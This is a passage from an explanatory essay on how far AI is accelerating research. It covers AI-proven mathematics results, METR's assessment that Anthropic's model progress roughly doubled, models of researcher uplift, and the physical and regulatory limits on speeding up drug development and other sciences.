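People who expect gradual acceleration can point out that a theorem nobody understands is not yet fully part of human knowledge. Aaronson thinks it might take years to understand the new solutions. Mathematicians are still discussing how departments should judge candidates for jobs and promotion.

None of this seems to have slowed the discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing major results throughout October and November while mathematicians were still studying the first batch. An AI can build on a theorem as soon as a computer has checked the proof in Lean, whether or not anyone understands it. Several papers in the October release already used the new result on the primes. This is evidence against the claim that research can go only as fast as human researchers can absorb it.

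People still have to understand the results to use them well, and perhaps to decide what to study next. If mathematicians fall too far behind, they will find it harder to tell which new questions are worth asking. Unless the AI systems had research taste of their own, they would then keep making discoveries that people had less and less reason to care about.

### Why other fields may not follow

Mathematics has a rare combination of advantages for AI. Checking a proof takes little effort, and the work doesn't require a laboratory. The written record contains nearly everything a newcomer needs. Mathematicians have spent centuries collecting open problems, many of which are precisely stated and considered important.

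When OpenAI announced its results on October 26, it had Lean proofs for those in mathematics and computer science. But a third result, on the mathematical foundations of the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, was still with a group of outside experts that included a Nobel Prize–winning physicist. That work involved no experiments, whereas a chemist or biologist would also have to wait for them.

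AI research falls somewhere in between, because a program can check some results quickly but cannot confirm that a research direction is worth pursuing. In the same year that AI settled famous conjectures, the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering for two open-ended AI projects but wrote papers that experts rejected. Those agents used publicly available models, while many of the famous proofs came from unreleased ones, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in AI research.

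Solving these problems also does not automatically improve AI. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for OpenAI's October result on the primes, and the new bound on matrix multiplication does not provide a faster program for today's chips. The skills behind the proofs could matter more. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, so the same systems might soon speed up AI research. But he adds that they might still struggle to plan a wedding even if they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

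## How much has AI already sped up research inside AI companies?

Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and help from AI is probably the main reason. The best evidence comes from a report that METR published on November 5, 2026, under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models. METR received free use of Anthropic's AI but no payment. One team member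 had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

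The estimate's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, the past year would have brought only about five extra weeks of progress.

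When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

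METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagree about the causes. As dprkay notes, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

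One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw "signs of life."

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

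The redactions matter most for predicting whether AI research will keep accelerating. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on whether shortages of computing power will slow AI research, but outsiders can't check it against the redacted evidence. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

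Anthropic's public statements have been less informative than its private ones. The risk report it published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

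The number 2 matters because the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

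The doubling METR reports does not quite show that Anthropic's progress has reached the policy's threshold, which is twice the *fastest* sustained pace. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it says may have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if Anthropic's progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying how much its researchers get done by far more than two. This multiplier is called *uplift*.

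Effective compute depends on both training compute and algorithms, and AI researchers improve only the algorithms. If better algorithms had been responsible for half of all progress and growing training compute for the other half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total progress while training compute grew at its old rate. If algorithms had been responsible for two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

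The second step goes from algorithms to labor. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes a simple formula in which labor and experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labor × experimental compute)

If AI adds labor but no computing power, improving algorithms twice as fast takes four times the labor, and improving them three times as fast takes nine times. The equal weighting is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

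| Weight of labor in the formula | Labor needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Labor needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One-half | 4 times | 9 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate that labor makes up about a third of research spending would put Anthropic in the top row.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When research goes twice as fast, the easy ideas also run out twice as fast. Suppose a company used to have to double its labor every year to maintain its pace. To maintain twice that pace, it would have to quadruple its labor every year. If hiring still only doubles its labor, AI has to supply the other doubling. An uplift of 6 would then have to grow to about 8.5 after six months and 12 after a year to keep progress from slowing down. Cotra concludes that Anthropic's uplift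 might now be about 10, though she considers this very uncertain.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This would be a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

This argument magnifies any error in the starting figure. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, and labor and experiments matter equally, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies about twice the labor and its high figure of 3 implies 16 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The argument is good evidence that uplift is larger than the speed-up in overall progress, but poor evidence for the specific figure of 10.

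The same reasoning in the other direction had led to much lower expectations. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up AI progress as a whole by only 15% to 20%. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, and research also needs experiments. For example, if a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes all research labor 1.4 times as productive, algorithms improve only about 18% faster under Cotra's formula.

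If METR is right about both the pace of algorithmic progress and its cause, computing power has probably limited that progress less so far than the most pessimistic estimates suggest. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments were 0.5, algorithms could improve at most twice as fast without extra experimental compute, which is less than the 2.5-fold speed-up in METR's result.

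### What does eight times as much code mean?

Anthropic's own evidence is more direct but harder to interpret. In its essay on AI that builds itself, the company reported that its engineers now release eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Much of that code could be worth very little, because when code takes minutes to write, people add features and tools that were never worth a day's work. A hundred lines that make training more efficient also count the same as a hundred lines for an unused internal dashboard.

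In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much uplift the eightfold increase implies. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His model divides a researcher's time between writing code and everything else, such as planning and interpreting experiments. When AI speeds up coding, researchers can shift time toward whichever kind of work is now more valuable.

In this model, the answer hardly depends on how well additional code can substitute for other work. The table shows three cases, assuming that coding originally took half of researchers' time. The figures in the middle row and the last uplift follow from the same equations.

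| How well code replaces other work | How much faster AI makes coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 2.8 |
| Very well (elasticity 3) | 4.2 times | 3.1 |

In the top row, researchers spend less time on code because other work holds them up, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much of it. In the bottom row, they spend nearly all their time on code, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code. The uplift is about 3 in every case.

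The result depends more on how much of the work was coding to begin with. If coding originally took only a quarter of researchers' time, the middle case gives an uplift of 1.7. The model also assumes the new code is as useful as the old. A reader of the note objected that a team can now test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. If eight times as much code is worth only three times as much, the middle case again gives 1.7. This evidence makes an uplift above 2 plausible, but an increase in code cannot establish it.

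OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI. dprkay reads one of the graphs as showing that a researcher who used AI more heavily than 90% of colleagues spent about $7,500 a day on it by August 15, roughly twice as much as on July 10. The graph doesn't measure how many discoveries this spending produced. dprkay expects the spending to become unaffordable after a few more doublings, even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of its prices.

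### When researchers report their own speed

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger gains. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites reports of a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls put the gain from their best internal model at about 12-fold.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. But METR gave the polls little weight, and accounts of them differ. Brinsa calls 12 the average answer, whereas EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says estimates went as high as 12. If 12 was the highest answer, the polls agree much less with Cotra's estimate.

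People may also report how much AI has sped up certain tasks instead of the whole project. Someone who gets a new model naturally thinks of the tasks it has sped up most, not of the ones that now delay the rest of the project.

METR (2026) tried to reduce this problem in its May survey by asking separately about speed (how much faster people completed their tasks with AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership). Respondents reported about three times the speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. They may have spent some of the time they saved on tasks that would not have been worth doing without AI. For example, a researcher who makes 30 charts in the time it once took to make ten is three times as fast, but the extra 20 charts may be of little use.

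Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic relied on a survey of its staff in February to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the survey inadequate because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no."

A randomized trial would not rely on people's impressions, but AI has become too popular for one to work well. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20%. METR began a larger trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results of that second trial. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to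 work without AI. Others did not submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI helps, so the slowdown in the first trial is a poor guide to AI's current effect on programmers.

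### Was Mythos Preview a one-time jump?

Even if Anthropic's recent scores are accurate, the steeper trend might come from a single unusually good model. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 14. The index would rise by 29 points that year, almost twice its usual pace, but by only 15 the next year.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is the obvious candidate. It came from a new family of models that appears to be larger than the Opus models before it. People raised this possibility before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was skeptical of it but considers it a reasonable reading of the public models alone. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

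METR's main evidence against Mythos Preview being a one-time jump is that the later, unreleased models improved faster than the old pace. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz, and METR says they make a lasting change look more likely.

There could still have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the trend afterward was 1.63 times as steep as before. It was 1.69 times as steep if the change began ten weeks after an early version of the model, giving researchers time to benefit from it. Dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. These are one reader's fits to a handful of models with wide error bars, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the measured acceleration.

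The size of Mythos Preview is still a complication. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that the trend in training compute could be steady even if Mythos Preview used much more than the Opus models released around the same time, because Mythos Preview would be on the trend and the Opus models below it.

The timing of an acceleration is also weak evidence about its cause. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which people invented, so a faster trend does not by itself show that AI is improving AI.

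### Benchmarks and a share sale

Another objection, which predates METR's assessment, is that Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks in its own index. That would raise their scores without improving their other work as much. METR accepts that such tuning could have inflated its estimate. It also notes that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The estimate is only 1.4 when all developers are included, which is a reason to treat 1.9 as an upper-middle estimate rather than the most likely one.

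It is harder to tune a model for revenue than for a benchmark, but combined revenue can mislead because its growth can speed up even when no company grows faster than before. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

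Anthropic also had a financial reason to appear to be accelerating, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors will pay more for a company whose AI is improving itself. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which requests for data to grant. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

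However, Anthropic's behavior does not look like simple exaggeration. In August it told the public that the speed-up was less than twofold while privately considering a higher figure plausible. It also had reasons to play down the acceleration, since crossing the threshold in its safety policy would invite more scrutiny. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that might have impressed investors from METR's assessment.

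According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, nearly everything outsiders know about the automation of AI research comes from patchy information that companies choose to release. An independent assessment is much better than a company's own announcement, but this one covers only one company, which volunteered.

### Would a sharp break start like this?

Both sides should expect a doubling at this stage. On the gradual view, AI speeds up programming, and people then spend more of their time on the work it does badly. On the sharp-break view, the break begins only once AI matches the best human researchers, and AI does not yet do the most important parts of model training without them. Progress could still speed up modestly before then.

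The doubling counts against the most skeptical version of the gradual view, in which AI saves time on small tasks without noticeably affecting overall progress. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The doubling also fits the idea that collectives drive progress, since it came from people and many copies of AI working together in one company.

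How the pace changes from here would be more informative. Cotra's third step implies that if hiring and computing power grow as before, AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace. If that help stops growing, progress should slow down again. The sharp-break argument requires the help to grow fast enough that the pace keeps rising.

If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, Anthropic's index would rise by about 15 points in the next six months. If the pace instead doubled every six months, the index would rise by about 22 points. The 7-point difference equals more than five months of progress at the old rate, so it might show up fairly soon, though the uncertainty in the scores could hide it. Even doubling every six months would not necessarily be a sharp break, because the pace would take almost two years to go from 2 to 30 times the old rate. If it doubled every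 three months, that would take about one year.

To make this comparison, outsiders would need new models' scores from the day employees start using them, along with the growth of staff, training compute and experimental compute. They would also need a separate measure of open-ended research, because AI can improve at well-specified tasks without getting better at choosing good questions. Companies could measure AI's own contribution by randomly giving some research teams an older model for a few months and comparing what the teams discover. If each new model raises the teams' output by more than the last one did, the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate of the loop's strength, about 0.6, relied on employees' reports.

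## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of science?

The doubling in Anthropic's pace applies only to well-specified tasks, and much of science is messier and slower. A chemist may need a furnace for a week, and a doctor may have to follow patients for years. AI could therefore improve quickly at AI research while medicine sped up only a little.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. If improved algorithms make AI better at finding further improvements, progress can accelerate even if AI gets no better at other work, such as running a hospital.

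Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose that after a tenfold gain in efficiency, algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast as before, but each further 1% improvement raises broad capabilities by only half as much. Broad capabilities then grow at 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times their old rate, a fifth slower than before, even though AI research has sped up.

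AI progress could speed up in only a few fields if ordinary training makes AI better than people at optimizing algorithms, where it can check its own work, but companies lack the data to do the same for practical jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to favor software, games and mathematics, and perhaps the parts of chemistry that can be done on computers, while messier fields progress slowly. The 2026 results in mathematics fit this pattern well.

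Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may be poor forecasters, and the survey predates the strongest models of 2026, but a gain of about half a percent a year is much smaller than the gains Anthropic's engineers report.

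### What happens after an invention?

Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials, and regulation take time. If an AI had a correct idea for treating a disease, someone would still have to find the money, grow the cells, and test the treatment on animals. A grant application alone can take most of a year. The treatment would then need approval from an ethics committee, human trials, approval from a regulator, a factory to make it, and hospitals to buy it.

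*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this argument. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and the slower spread of use as organizations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limits, and faster invention shortens only the first.

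Their newer essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernize it are obvious. Better technology has long been available, so inventing more would not help.

Products also improve through use, which takes time. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo had to test each improvement to its cars on real roads. When the essay appeared, the cars had been in development for about 20 years, and Waymo still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow.

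But some delays disappear quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of people on the free version of ChatGPT used them on a given day, according to O'Reilly. Then GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat the slow start as evidence that adoption lags behind capability, but the episode is equally good evidence that a company can sometimes end the lag with one change to its product.

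By the same argument, they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, which avoids most institutional delays. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) leaves more room for a break than the earlier essays did. Narayanan says the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, though he still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

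### One drug, from 2019 to 2030

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a good test of where AI saves time. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

| Stage | Date | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | About August 2019 to February 2021 | Yes, to 18 months |
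| Laboratory and animal safety tests | Mostly 2021 | Not noticeably |
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | Began February 2022 | Not noticeably |
| Phase 2a, a first test in patients | Began mid-2023, first results November 2024 | Not noticeably |
| Phase 3, the large test that regulators usually require | First patient September 9, 2026 | Not so far |
| Approval, if all goes well | Late 2029 to late 2030 | Unknown |

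Insilico says the early work normally takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI saved 1 to 2.5 years. The later dates come from the company's September 2026 announcement of the Phase 3 trial, whose lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years. The drug would then have taken 10 to 11 years in total, and AI would have cut that total by 8% to 20%. Even if AI had chosen the protein and designed the molecule in an afternoon, the remaining stages would still have taken at least 8.5 years.

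The trials were necessary because nobody could have known from the drug's design whether it worked. In the Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 participants, with fewer than 20 in each of those two groups.

But some of the ten years went to work other than watching patients. Twenty-two months passed between the first Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 patient. Much of that time probably went to raising money, consulting regulators and preparing hospitals, which don't depend on how fast lungs scar.

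### More code and more papers

The gap between activity and results is clearest in programming, because AI has changed programming most. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. At 180%, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not keep pace either, so the additional software may have been of little use.

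Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same course. In September 2026 he responded to the Anthropic figures, in which AI did 26% of research and development work with only broad supervision and 0% at the highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale. He argues that handing a task to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Once AI does every task that people can specify, he expects people to do the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. His argument depends on how much of that work there is, because the human share limits the speed-up, as it did in the ten-week project, but he gives no estimate.

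The number of papers is science's equivalent of coding activity. A 2025 study in *Science* by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models began posting a third to a half more papers, according to The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*. People whose first language is not English gained most. The increase in papers doesn't measure their quality, and the study also found that AI has made quality harder to judge. More sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for those written with its help.

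A larger study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature*, suggests that AI also narrows what scientists work on. It examined about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and the papers that followed up on it engaged with one another 22% less. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that these are associations. Ambitious scientists in crowded fields may be quicker to take up AI. The *Nature* study also covers decades of older AI, much of which could only find patterns in large datasets, so scientists used it where such datasets existed.

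Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), suggest that AI may even slow discovery. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures of progress stayed level or declined. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015, though prize committees may also have become slower to recognize good work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the growth in papers is partly to blame, because scientists can't read everything and so fall back on work that is already famous, overlooking unusual ideas. If they are right, using AI to write more papers would not relieve the bottleneck, which is how much scientists can read.

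They also worry about mistakes. Before language models became common, researchers had already found errors in how more than 600 papers across 30 fields used machine learning. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

One reader fairly objected that the essay discusses AI much like that of July 2025, while the people who promise a century of progress in a decade have very different systems in mind. An AI that could read every paper would not have to rely on the famous ones, and it might find errors faster than people make them. But biologists have nothing like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, to check the AI's findings.

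Meanwhile, reviewers have more to do. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) describes how having people carefully check AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive. Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, roughly doubled for 2027 despite a new limit of five per author. Some reviewers are also using AI to write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a major AI conference. If AI reviews AI-written papers badly, submissions and AI-written reviews can both increase without anybody learning more.

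### Is research where most of the value lies?

The economic researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research is the main way AI will change the world. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that deliberate research explains only a modest part of economic growth, and that much of the rest comes from giving workers more and better equipment. They also think that an AI able to do everything a researcher does, including the practical work, could do most other jobs too. On this view, AI will spread through ordinary work before it fully automates science.

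The argument concerns economic value, so it does not directly rule out a sharp break in research capability. To produce one, an AI company would need to automate only its own research, which involves very little physical work. It is also hard to say how much growth comes from research, since a discovery's economic benefits can take decades to appear and often go mostly to other companies.

Broad automation could loosen many of the limits on science. If robots could do the work of laboratory technicians, builders and factory staff, a university could run experiments at night and a drug company could open a factory sooner. The rest of science might then speed up a few years after AI research did, once there were enough robots.

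### Could AI get around the waiting?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He acknowledges that experiments and trials take time. But he thinks a few powerful discoveries and tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that much more intelligence would produce many more of them.

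Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, answers predictions that AI will speed up science with the "productivity paradox" of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganized their work around computers, so this history is better evidence for a delay than for a permanent failure.

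**Choosing better experiments.** About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose candidates that succeeded twice as often, patients would get twice as many new drugs, even if trials took just as long. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. That is similar to the rate for other drugs, but only about ten AI-discovered drugs had finished Phase 2, so the figure could easily change. For now, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting what will cure a disease.

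Drugs that work much better would also need smaller trials. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is:

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations of the normal variation between patients. A trial of a drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and one with an effect of 0.4 needs only 100. Recruiting 200 people is a lot quicker than recruiting 800. But safety testing still requires many patients. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000.

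**Simulation.** Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best example of a computer replacing laboratory work. It predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while an experiment can take months or years, and by 2022 it had done this for about 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. No comparable collection exists for how whole human bodies respond to new drugs, and building one would require many experiments.

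**Automated laboratories.** In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) reexamined the results and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In many cases, its software seemed to have mistaken a known compound for a new one. The lab did work quickly, because its robots could mix and heat powders around the clock, but it made mistakes in judging the results, as AI agents have also done in AI research.

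**Running many trials at once.** The British RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at the same time in ordinary hospitals, with very little paperwork. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and by mid-June had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. This required permission and organization, but no AI. The researchers also had thousands of patients and could count deaths after 28 days. A trial for a disease that progresses over years could reduce paperwork in the same way, but would still take much longer to produce results.

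COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best evidence on how far determined people can shorten the whole process. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Design took almost no time, as it might with very capable AI, and everything else still took eleven months. That was with governments paying for factories in advance, tens of thousands of volunteers, and a virus so common that the trial quickly produced enough infections to compare. But vaccines had often taken ten years, so most of the usual delay was evidently avoidable. (Moderna also benefited from decades of earlier research on the technology.)

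### Which delays could people remove?

Some of the waiting comes from nature and some from rules, budgets and habits:

| Delay | Source | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases progressing and side effects appearing | Physical | Early signs that reliably predict the outcome |
| Growing cells and raising animals | Mostly physical | More experiments at once, fewer wasted ones |
| Building laboratories and factories | Both | Robots, money, faster permits |
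| Finding patients for trials | Mostly rules and organization | Simpler trials in ordinary hospitals |
| Regulators' decisions | Rules and staffing | Reviewing results as they arrive |
| Grants and peer review | Rules and habits | Quicker funding, reliable automated checks |
| Doctors and companies changing how they work | Mostly habits and laws | Training, better products |

Regulators can move faster when they choose to. The United States Food and Drug Administration normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six for urgent cases. In 2025 it began a program that aims to decide in one to two months.

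Many of the rules exist for good reasons, though. Roughly four in ten drugs that enter Phase 3 fail there, after doing well in earlier trials. Skipping Phase 3 would save years but put many useless or harmful drugs on the market. People would have to trust AI's predictions a great deal before giving up that protection, and they could develop that trust only by comparing the predictions with real trial results.

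Suppose a drug like rentosertib faced no avoidable delays. AI designs the molecule in a day, safety tests take six months, the first two phases take three months each, Phase 3 follows every patient for a year, and the regulator decides in two months. The drug reaches patients in a little over two years, about five times as fast as rentosertib is likely to. Combined with better drug candidates and more trials at once, that could produce the tenfold acceleration Amodei predicts. It would be an extraordinary change in medicine, but still a gradual acceleration. During the year of Phase 3, an AI company with three-month training runs could build four new generations of AI.

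## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

Some well-known forecasters now think AI will probably match or surpass the best AI researchers in 2027, much sooner than they thought a few months earlier. Others have looked at the same evidence and still consider an intelligence explosion in the next three years unlikely. The two groups' forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events.

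### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the others came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology companies. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, what companies would do with such systems and how to reduce the risks.

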